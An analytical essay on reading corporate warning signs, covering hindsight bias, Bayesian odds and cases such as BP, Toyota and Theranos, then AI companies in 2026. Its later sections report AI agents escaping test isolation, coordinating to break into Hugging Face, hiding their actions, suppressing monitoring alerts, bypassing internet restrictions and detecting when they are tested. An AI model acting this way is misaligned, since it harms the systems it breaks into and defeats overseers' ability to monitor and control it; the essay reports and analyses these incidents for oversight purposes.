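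Students who had not read the outcome of a war between the British and the Gurkhas gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, and students who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Students who had read a false report that the Gurkhas won gave that outcome a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% among those who had read no outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and students who had read an outcome rated it more likely in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

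The students also disagreed about which facts mattered. According to the passage, British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of importance, students rated this fact 5.78 if they believed the British had won and 4.11 if they believed the Gurkhas had. Fischhoff quoted the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of Pearl Harbor that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Readers of the Deepwater Horizon inquiry probably also give more weight to the rig's old citations over its blowout preventer because they know about the disaster.

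Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In the second experiment, 80 students tried to answer as they would have without knowing it, and the average shift was still 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered, and the shift was 8.7 points. Anyone who asks what BP's neighbours should have expected in 2004 has the same task as those 94 students, and will probably credit the neighbours with too much foresight.

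Some of the change may be real learning, as Fischhoff accepted. A person who hears that a distillation tower overflowed has learned something true about such towers and can reasonably worry more about the next one. The mistake is to assume that people knew this before the accident.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists one successful attempt to reproduce the result and two failures. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a shift of 0.6 standard deviations. Fischhoff's groups had only about 20 students each, so the direction of his result is more reliable than its size.

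### How much a sign should change the odds

A form of Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which a sign should change an observer's estimate:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 1 in 200 chance is odds of 1 to 199. The likelihood ratio is the share of failing firms that show the warning sign, divided by the share of other firms that show it.

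In an invented example, one firm in 200 has a disaster in a given decade. A warning sign, such as a deep cut in maintenance, appears at 80% of those firms and 20% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4, so seeing the sign raises the odds of a disaster from 1:199 to 4:199, and the probability from 0.5% to about 2%. The table gives the same figures for 1,000 firms.

| | Disaster | No disaster | Total |
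|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 4 | 199 | 203 |
| Sign absent | 1 | 796 | 797 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

An observer who raised the alarm at every firm with the sign would catch four of the five disasters, but 199 of the 203 alarms would be false. A firm without the sign would have about a 0.13% chance of disaster, so the sign's absence is mildly reassuring.

Someone who read only about the failed firms would learn that 80% of them had cut maintenance, but not that 20% of the other firms had too. The case studies would be the same whatever the second figure was. If 80% of the other firms had also cut maintenance, the sign would be worthless. If only 2% had, the likelihood ratio would be 40, and a firm that cut maintenance would have about a 17% chance of a disaster.

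Fischhoff found that telling students the outcome roughly doubled the odds they gave it. At that rate, someone looking back in this example would remember a 2% chance as nearly 4%. The distortion might be larger for real disasters, because it was greatest for unlikely outcomes and he tested none that students had given less than about a 6% chance.

### Several signs with one cause

Suppose an observer finds three signs at one firm, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the ratios gives 64, which implies about a 24% chance of disaster. That is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that having one sign does not make another more likely, either among firms that fail or among firms that don't.

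Warning signs at the same firm are rarely independent. At Texas City, one order to cut fixed costs by a quarter led to less training and fewer inspection staff. If a cut of that size always has these effects, an observer who already knows about the cut learns nothing more from them, and the likelihood ratio stays at 4.

Warning signs usually overlap only partly, and the ratio for each extra sign must be calculated from firms that already have the earlier ones. If 90% of the failing firms with a budget cut also had thin staffing, as did 75% of the surviving firms with a cut, then thin staffing has a ratio of 1.2 and raises the chance of a disaster from 2% to only 2.4%.

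By the summer of 2017, PG&E had a penalty, a conviction and a court-appointed monitor on its record. All three followed from the San Bruno explosion, so together they were little more evidence than a single warning sign. The Butte Fire was a separate failure, so it added more evidence.

### Health start-ups that publish little

Theranos had published almost no research, as John Ioannidis pointed out in 2015. To find out how unusual that was, he later worked with Ioana Cristea and Eli Cahan to examine 47 health companies that investors had valued at more than $1 billion. Eighteen were still private start-ups, and 29 had gone public or been acquired. According to MedCity News' *Health unicorns’ valuations often outweigh their body of peer-reviewed research, study finds*, only 34 of the 425 papers from the private companies were highly cited, compared with 47 of the 413 from the others.

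Three of the 18 private companies had published nothing and two had published one paper each, according to HealthExec. Most of the 18 have not turned out like Theranos, so publishing little or nothing is common among companies that do not collapse. Even if every fraudulent company published that little, the sign would be at most about 3.6 times as common among fraudulent companies as among the rest, where its frequency is 5 in 18 (a likelihood ratio of 3.6). *Voice is the New Blood*, an analysis of start-ups that use artificial intelligence to detect illness from a person's voice, explains that publishing takes time and money and does not affect what investors will pay.

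The result depends heavily on which companies were counted. The five that had published least include Oscar Health, an insurer, and Zocdoc, a service for booking appointments, neither of which has a medical device to prove. Counting only companies with a new test or treatment might make a lack of publications look like a better warning sign. According to The Stanford Daily, Racquel Bracken, a health investor, objected that the researchers had chosen mostly digital companies, and Cahan replied that fewer than a third were digital.

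Some apparent false alarms may have been justified. Acerta Pharma had only one highly cited paper when AstraZeneca bought it for more than $7 billion, and The Stanford Daily reported that Acerta had fabricated early data on its leukaemia drug. Most corporate fraud probably goes undetected, so a few companies counted as healthy may not be.

### Kenneth Abbott and the Atlantis platform

In April 2009 Kenneth Abbott, a contractor who had worked for several months in BP's Atlantis project offices, sued the company. He alleged that BP lacked engineer-approved drawings for its Atlantis oil platform in the Gulf of Mexico, and that this made the platform dangerous. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, he went to court again to stop the platform operating. He warned of an accident that could "dwarf" the earlier spill, ProPublica reported. To an outsider his warning looked stronger than anything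 available before the blowout, because a named insider had described a specific fault at one BP platform.

The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), which replaced the MMS, interviewed 29 people and examined more than 3,400 drawings and related documents. BOEMRE (2011) announced that most of the allegations were unfounded and that it had no evidence the paperwork had made the platform unsafe. BP's database of drawings was disorganised, and some drawings lacked stamps or signatures. But the crew worked from separate sets of documents a BP team had assembled before production started, according to BOEMRE's *BP’s Atlantis Oil and Gas Production Platform* (2011).

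Part of the confusion over the Atlantis drawings came from a safety repair. In 2006 BP found a flaw in the metal of underwater equipment at another field, so it raised and rebuilt similar equipment at Atlantis. That left the project with drawings for several generations of the same parts. The untidy records were therefore a poor sign of neglect, since careful maintenance had helped to cause them.

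In August 2014, a federal judge in the Southern District of Texas threw out Abbott's case, *Abbott, et al. v. BP Exploration and Production Inc et al*. He noted that Atlantis had run for seven years without an incident, and wrote of the plaintiffs, "They have not blown a whistle. They have blown their own horn." Seven years without an incident is weak evidence of safety, however, because serious accidents are rare even on a badly run platform.

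In *Abbott v. BP Exploration & Production* (2017), the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on narrower grounds, without ruling on whether the Atlantis platform was safe. The judges relied on the government's decision, after an investigation, to let the platform keep operating, and on the plaintiffs' failure to show that an accident would harm them in particular.

The regulator did not investigate everything either. The Interior Department's Office of Inspector General's *BP Atlantis* (2013) did not support a claim that the investigation was flawed, but found that managers had deliberately limited it to documents. Structural engineers on the team objected, and they and their managers never agreed on whether the relevant rules covered underwater equipment. According to the House Natural Resources Committee Democrats' *Federal investigators suppressed safety concerns with BP Atlantis oil platform,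 lawmaker says*, all three structural engineers wanted the final report to mention signs of trouble with some underwater parts, but the bureau left them out. Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group that had joined Abbott's suit, asked the trial judge to reconsider for this reason. On the evidence so far, Abbott was right that BP's records were a mess but probably wrong that they threatened a catastrophe.

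### Toyota and sudden acceleration

In August 2009 a Toyota-made Lexus accelerated out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing four people. Toyota recalled millions of cars over the following months. Congress held seven hearings in 2010, where some witnesses blamed hidden faults in the electronic throttle controls.

The complaints seemed to support them. In the almost ten years before the October 2009 recall, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, had received 11 complaints about fatal incidents that might have involved unintended acceleration in Toyotas. In the next five months it received 39.

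Publicity explains most of the increase. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) reports that half of those 39 incidents were more than two years old, and some dated from 2001. Of the 75 fatal incidents that people had reported by the end of 2010, 22 involved cars without an electronic throttle. Publicity prompts complaints about sound cars as well as faulty ones, so a high count becomes weaker evidence of a defect.

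NASA engineers checked more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's software for NHTSA, and the two agencies exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation. They found no electronic fault that could cause dangerous high-speed acceleration, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019). NHTSA concluded that in most low-speed cases the driver had probably pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. NASA accepted that two faults could in theory combine to open the throttle, but had no evidence that this had happened on the road. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm that studies vehicle defects, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to check how the agencies reached these conclusions.

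Toyota's cars had two real mechanical defects. Floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, and some pedals stuck. Toyota recalled nearly eight million cars in the United States for these faults and paid $48.8 million in penalties over the timing of its recalls.

NHTSA opened an investigation into trapped pedals in March 2007, after only five complaints about one Lexus model. Toyota recalled 55,000 floor mats that September, but NHTSA later judged the recall insufficient. The car in the San Diego crash had a mat from a different Lexus, and its previous driver had told the dealer about a trapped pedal. The five early complaints pointed to a real defect, but the far larger number in 2010 did not lead NHTSA to a new one.

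### When a weak sign justifies an inspection

A warning sign that is wrong 98% of the time can still be worth acting on if an inspection costs less than it saves on average. The average saving is the chance of a disaster, multiplied by the share of disasters the inspection would prevent, multiplied by the cost of a disaster.

Suppose a disaster at one of the 1,000 invented firms costs $1 billion, counting deaths, injuries and damage. A thorough inspection costs $200,000 and cuts a firm's risk of disaster by a tenth. Random inspections in California reduced ordinary injuries by roughly that proportion, but inspections may be more or less effective at preventing explosions.

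At a firm with the sign, an inspection would save about $2 million on average (2% × 10% × $1 billion), ten times its cost. At a firm without the sign, it would save about $125,000, less than it costs. A regulator should therefore inspect the 203 firms with the sign, for about $41 million in all, although 199 of them would not have had a disaster.

The same sign would not justify closing a plant. A 2% chance of losing $1 billion is an average loss of $20 million. The Texas City refinery made over $1 billion in 2004, so closing a similar plant for a year would cost about 50 times the average loss it prevented.

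Even a false alarm can lead inspectors to something useful. At Atlantis they found that BP had failed to file drawings of changes to some safety equipment, and BP then supplied them. NHTSA staff still read every complaint, and the agency calls complaints "a valuable defect screening tool" despite the effects of publicity.

The calculation assumes that inspectors look where the fault is. If they examine only what the complaint mentions, they may miss other dangers. The structural engineers feared this when their managers limited the Atlantis investigation to paperwork.

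## Warning signs that AI companies share with these firms

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published a prospectus for selling shares on October 26, 2026, amended it on November 2 and listed on the Nasdaq on November 19. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but was still private in December, so outsiders know its finances mostly from leaks. Outsiders can therefore check Anthropic more easily for the financial signs found at BP, PG&E, Boeing and Theranos. OpenAI has a fuller public record of staff warnings and of a failure that outsiders might have foreseen.

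### Anthropic's cash and commitments

Unlike Theranos, Anthropic has plenty of money. On September 30 it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal. The November share sale raised another $81.3 billion, or $107.3 billion including a private sale of shares to six technology companies. Theranos had enough cash for about two months when it launched its blood tests with Walgreens.

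Anthropic's business roughly breaks even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17.0 billion. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. Anthropic also took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations to charity, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

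The more worrying figure is the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. That is nearly seven times the company's cash, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The due dates matter more than the total. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that about $69.8 billion falls due within a year of September 30, and about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic's cash in September was almost twice the first year's payments. The remaining $378 billion or so due by the end of 2030 averages $116 billion a year, about 1.7 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic can pay that only if it keeps growing or keeps raising money.

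Anthropic has to pay for much of its compute whether or not it uses it, although either it or SpaceXAI can cancel agreements worth up to $120.5 billion at 90 days' notice after early 2027. Its income is less certain, because about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic was not short of cash in late 2026, but a fall in demand could change that, and Cohn and Wardlaw found more injuries at companies that were short of cash.

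Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus for his newsletter thezvi, reported that Anthropic's bonds were rated BB+, one grade below investment grade. As at PG&E, the public can learn little about danger from the grade. Mowshowitz gave an extreme reason, that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

### Pressure to grow instead of pressure to cut

The main difference from BP is that Anthropic's spending is rising. BP ordered a 25% cut in fixed costs at a refinery that was already worn out, whereas Anthropic's research and development costs rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). An outsider would find no budget cut in Anthropic's accounts, and the company has no ageing plant to neglect.

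AI companies are under pressure to release models quickly. In a draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September, Anthropic told investors that new models bring in customers and revenue, and that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Safety research competes with model development for the same compute, money and skilled researchers. Anthropic also has to decide when it has tested a model enough to release it, and it acknowledged that its safeguards might prove inadequate, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026).

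The competitive pressure on AI companies is closer to Boeing's situation in 2011 than to BP's in 1999. Boeing launched the MAX within weeks of losing a large order to Airbus, and it later had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. At an AI company, a rushed schedule would show up as shorter tests or a known fault left for the next version, and outsiders can rarely see either.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, in The Business Times, pointed out that ten days later Anthropic released what it called its most powerful model yet. The release does not necessarily contradict Amodei's call, because he had asked for a slowdown across the industry, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a statement that Anthropic will not slow down alone. But a company that thinks slowing down alone is pointless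 may release models just as fast as one that does not care about safety, so the pace of releases is a poor way to tell careful developers from careless ones.

Going public adds investors' expectations to this pressure. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and early estimates of their value ranged from $92 at Morningstar to a two-year target of $155 at Melius Research. Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at firms that barely met analysts' forecasts, and Anthropic now has forecasts to meet. But its seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, and a trust created to protect the company's mission elects four of its seven directors. These arrangements should let managers miss a target without losing their jobs, but they also leave ordinary shareholders unable to make the founders slow down.

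Anthropic estimated in the filing that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion out of $33.2 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. This is the filing's clearest conflict between revenue and safety, because Anthropic keeps earning from such customers while it investigates them. Some of the violations may have nothing to do with safety, but outsiders can follow the figure from year to year, and Anthropic expects it to fall.

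### What the prospectus reveals about safety

The September draft gave no figure for spending on safety research. Readers can't calculate one from the public version, because Anthropic treats compute as a shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. In a blog post, Anthropic reported that in one sample week in July, 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety.

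Tom's Hardware estimated that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of compute in the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical and the two categories match, safety research used about $360 million of compute in those six months. Outsiders cannot check either condition, and they cannot tell whether the share is rising or whether 6% is enough. Even a rising share could be too small, as the maintenance budget at Texas City showed.

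Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that Anthropic gave 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risk factors, whereas SpaceX had used 38 of more than 250. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without enough safeguards. But Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks, which helps protect them from lawsuits. A warning that a company would publish whether or not its products were safe is almost no evidence about their safety. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had actually played the danger down, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated the problem of controlling its models as an ordinary technical matter.

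The passage on insurance is more informative. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic as writing that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers seem to agree. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money to pay for lawsuits. Outsiders have no insurer's price for the worst accidents, as was the case with BP, which chose to go without such cover. National Law Review expects insurers to develop AI policies as they once did for cyberattacks. If companies published the price of that cover, it could become a warning sign, as PG&E's wildfire bond did.

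Outsiders can compare Anthropic's conduct with its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models. In September 2023 the company promised to define the fourth level of its safety scale by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without the detailed definition it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy in October 2024 and that the version then in force set capability thresholds for the fourth level. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

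By November Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of research progress dramatically accelerated by AI. It was also considering making the policy stricter by requiring people to review decisions in some research processes. Amoco, which ran the Texas City refinery before BP, had an internal rule against vent stacks but found reasons not to apply it. Anthropic's changes are easier to follow because it publishes each version of the policy. When a company rewrites its limits as it approaches them, that is a public warning sign, but readers still have to judge whether each revision loosens the policy or corrects it.

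### Dismissals and resignations

OpenAI has lost or reorganised its safety staff several times. In May 2024 it disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on long-term risks, a year after announcing it. In October 2024 it disbanded a second team, which advised on readiness for more powerful AI. That team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned and wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness’ resigns*. The first leader of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracks catastrophic risks, moved to another post in July 2024. The second stepped down in 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare project, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported. OpenAI then divided the team's work among several other teams, under a committee whose chair changes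 every year.

Rapid turnover of this kind resembles the changes of manager at Texas City, but its significance depends on the reasons for it. Brundage also wrote that he had achieved what he set out to do and thought his research would have more influence outside the company. A company may spread safety work across its teams because it takes safety seriously or because it wants to do less of it, and the organisation chart doesn't show which.

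A sharper dispute followed around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate an attack that July on the software company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own for extended periods), according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. He wrote that managers told him verbally they had fired him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

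OpenAI replied that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach went further than they had admitted in their public letter. It denied ever dismissing an employee for raising concerns. Its full statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

The published statements do not show who is right. Someone who works closely with outside investigators has more chances to break a confidentiality rule, so the accusation and the grievance could both be partly true. Dyck and colleagues found that retaliation against whistleblowers is common, but that does not mean that most people dismissed from safety jobs are whistleblowers. OpenAI's later conduct is a better test. Korbak feared that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI said that it was finalising contracts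 with outside safety assessors and would announce the details within weeks. Outsiders can check whether it did, and whether the assessors are free to publish what they find.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they may discourage other employees from speaking up. Wang wrote that employees now knew they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups. A year in which few OpenAI employees raise concerns would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than before.

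Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, also resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. The Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision. He left before his shares in the company vested, according to an NDTV report that month, so leaving probably cost him a good deal of money, which makes his warning more credible. But the warning was about the direction of AI as a whole, so an outsider could not have used it to choose between Anthropic and its rivals.

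These warnings became public within days, much sooner than most of those at BP, Boeing and Theranos, but they are less specific. Cheung could name a machine that failed its quality checks, while most of the AI researchers have described a general direction or atmosphere. Korbak came closest to naming a fault when he wrote that he had warned colleagues for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

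### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, whose site hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. The break-in did far less harm than the disasters at BP or Boeing, but the same three tests apply to the signs that came before it.

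The table covers the facts an outsider could have read before July 11. One is that in February 2026 OpenAI took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with a "High" capability for cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026).

| Public before the attack | Did it concern this kind of failure? | Did it set OpenAI apart? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI disbanded two safety teams in 2024 | Barely, since they dealt with long-term risk and readiness | Possibly, but nobody had a comparable count for its rivals |
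| Its Preparedness team lost two leaders by 2025 | Partly, since the team's remit included cyberattacks and models acting on their own | Possibly, for the same reason |
| It rated a model "High" for cyberattacks in February 2026 | Partly, since it showed what a model could do if it got out | Probably not, since Anthropic's models could also break into real systems |

Like BP's estimate of how far a toxic cloud could spread from Texas City, the cyber rating described only how bad an accident could be.

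The best warning for OpenAI would have been an earlier failure of the same kind, and Anthropic had already had one. Four Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises that should not have had internet access. One gained administrator rights, changed settings and read someone's personal information. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the incidents dated back to April, but that Anthropic first disclosed some of them on July 30. That was more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had received an account in May, its engineers would have had a strong reason to check their own test environment. Transocean's warning about a North Sea well similarly failed to reach the Deepwater Horizon, although Transocean already knew about that incident, while Anthropic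 may not have known about its own until it went back and looked.

OpenAI says the problem behind the attack reaches beyond one company, and it agreed with the dismissed researchers that keeping the most capable models open to monitoring "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". Anthropic's record supports that view. It had attracted senior safety staff who left OpenAI and had published detailed safety rules, but still had unauthorised break-ins of its own. However, Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment and found no sign that its models had coordinated or deliberately evaded oversight, whereas hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together and some tried to hide what they had done. An outsider in June 2026 could reasonably have expected such an incident at some AI company, but had little basis for predicting which one, or that its agents would cooperate.

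The most useful facts emerged only afterwards. They include the agents' messages, how many agents took part, Korbak's internal warnings and the weaknesses in both companies' test environments.

### Pauses, a shelved release and published reports

Both companies also did things that count in their favour. After its incidents, Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training. Separately, it waited more than a month to start training a new advanced model so that it could improve the model's protection against theft. A month's delay is expensive for a company with $17 billion of quarterly revenue and rivals close behind.

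OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). At the end of September it held back a new model after poor results in safety tests, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*. In internal tests the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not reliably stayed within the limits its testers set, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The shelved release is the most encouraging of these signs. Boeing, by contrast, kept the MAX flying after the Lion Air crash, and Theranos went ahead with its tests in 2013 without validating them.

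OpenAI's decision to shelve the release is also bad news, because it means the company had built a model it could not reliably keep within bounds. A company that never shelves a release may have safer models or weaker tests. But the decision does show that somebody at OpenAI could stop a valuable product late in its schedule. At Boeing, neither Pierson nor the engineer who asked about MCAS relying on a single vane managed to do that.

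The pauses mostly followed incidents, much as PG&E tended to reform whichever part had just failed. The pauses did not prevent another incident. On September 20 an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training, and OpenAI announced another, wider pause, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

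OpenAI's openness after the attack is harder to find in the older cases. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine internal records, and their reports appeared about six weeks after the attack. Investigators of the Deepwater Horizon waited years for some of Transocean's documents. But OpenAI chose which groups to invite, and it later dismissed the employee who had been METR's main contact.

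OpenAI is still not publicly traded, which is an ambiguous sign. The Los Angeles Times linked Sam Altman's reluctance to list the company to growing safety risks, while Tom's Hardware mentioned widespread doubts about an AI bubble. Waiting spares OpenAI the pressure of quarterly results, but it also leaves outsiders without the accounts that Anthropic now has to publish.

Regulators have added little to the record so far. In October, the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic a formal demand for information about consumer protection, privacy and safety. The demand is not a finding of wrongdoing, and it does not single out Anthropic, because the inquiry covered the whole industry, as Reuters (2026) had already reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*.

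### How far the older cases carry over

Margaret O'Mara, a historian of the technology industry at the University of Washington, told Reuters that AI differs from earlier technologies because "the companies building it say it's world-changing while simultaneously saying it's dangerous". She said dot-com companies could promise growth that was both big and safe. AI companies differ just as much from Boeing, which left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and PG&E, which argued for years that its territory was unlike fire-prone southern California. An observer who treated denial as the main warning sign would therefore find little of it at Anthropic.

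A company that speaks openly about danger in general has not necessarily found a particular fault. David Hsu, who teaches management at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety". He called this a governance problem with consequences for society, not an ordinary technology risk. Byron Deeter, whose firm has invested in Anthropic, viewed the draft more favourably and praised the company for disclosing such risks unusually early.

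The comparison is weakest on engineering. Engineers knew how refinery towers and power lines fail, so an inspector could know which records to ask for. AI developers have no equally settled list of what to check. Anthropic also told investors that its ability to assess a model faces a "significant limitation" because the model may detect that it is being tested. Inspectors measuring corroded steel don't have this problem. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test could pass at a careful, well-funded company as easily as at a careless one, so a good safety culture is less reassuring at an AI company than at a refinery.

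## Warning signs outsiders cannot yet read at AI companies

Outsiders who worried about BP, PG&E or Boeing had some sources of information, though poor ones. Regulators inspected sites and issued citations to named companies, and independent investigators explained accidents. Injury and accident rates had agreed definitions, and engineers broadly agreed on what made a relief valve or aircraft safe. AI companies face only early versions of these checks, most of them less than a year old.

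### More than 80 losses of control

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, mainly over its agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI had recently admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found.

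California alleges that OpenAI's agents also broke into code databases, information websites and foreign government databases holding health information, and that one group of agents gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. The state says OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that agents had escaped their test environment. It wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

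No court has tested these claims, and the state pleaded them "based on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has not yet proved them. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their systems, which supports his point about the industry. But NPR reported that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents before the attack in ways its own researchers thought important.

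Even if the figure of 80 is accurate, outsiders cannot tell whether it is high. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents, so nobody outside knows how many came before July or how serious most of them were. An incident could be anything from a single agent querying an outside chatbot to an attack by hundreds of agents.

The figure also doesn't account for exposure, the amount of activity that produced the incidents. Airlines count accidents per million departures because a large airline will have more accidents than an equally safe small one. If one AI company lost control of its agents 80 times in 10 million hours of running them, and another did so 20 times in one million hours, the first would have four times as many incidents but a lower rate, 8 per million hours compared with 20.

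The company that looks hardest for problems can appear the most dangerous, as with complaints to a company hotline. A useful public count would therefore need an agreed definition of an incident, the number of hours it covers and some description of the monitoring.

### What companies must report under SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

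The definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

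The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so the loss of control alone was probably not reportable. But during a test of hacking rather than deception, some of the agents tried to hide what they had done, so OpenAI may have had to report the attack anyway. That depends on how much the attack raised the risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could dispute at length. A clearer candidate for mandatory reporting is OpenAI's disclosure in early October, cited in California's suit, that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

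Even when a company reports an incident, the public cannot read the report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records act. Reporters used freedom of information requests to get inspection reports on the Deepwater Horizon and maintenance records for PG&E's lines, but a request for an SB 53 report would fail. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, so an outsider might learn that developers reported 12 incidents but not that one company reported ten of them.

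The state can reasonably keep some information secret, because a report may describe a security weakness the company has not yet fixed, and companies may be more candid in private. Even so, it could publish the number of reports from each company after a delay of a few months.

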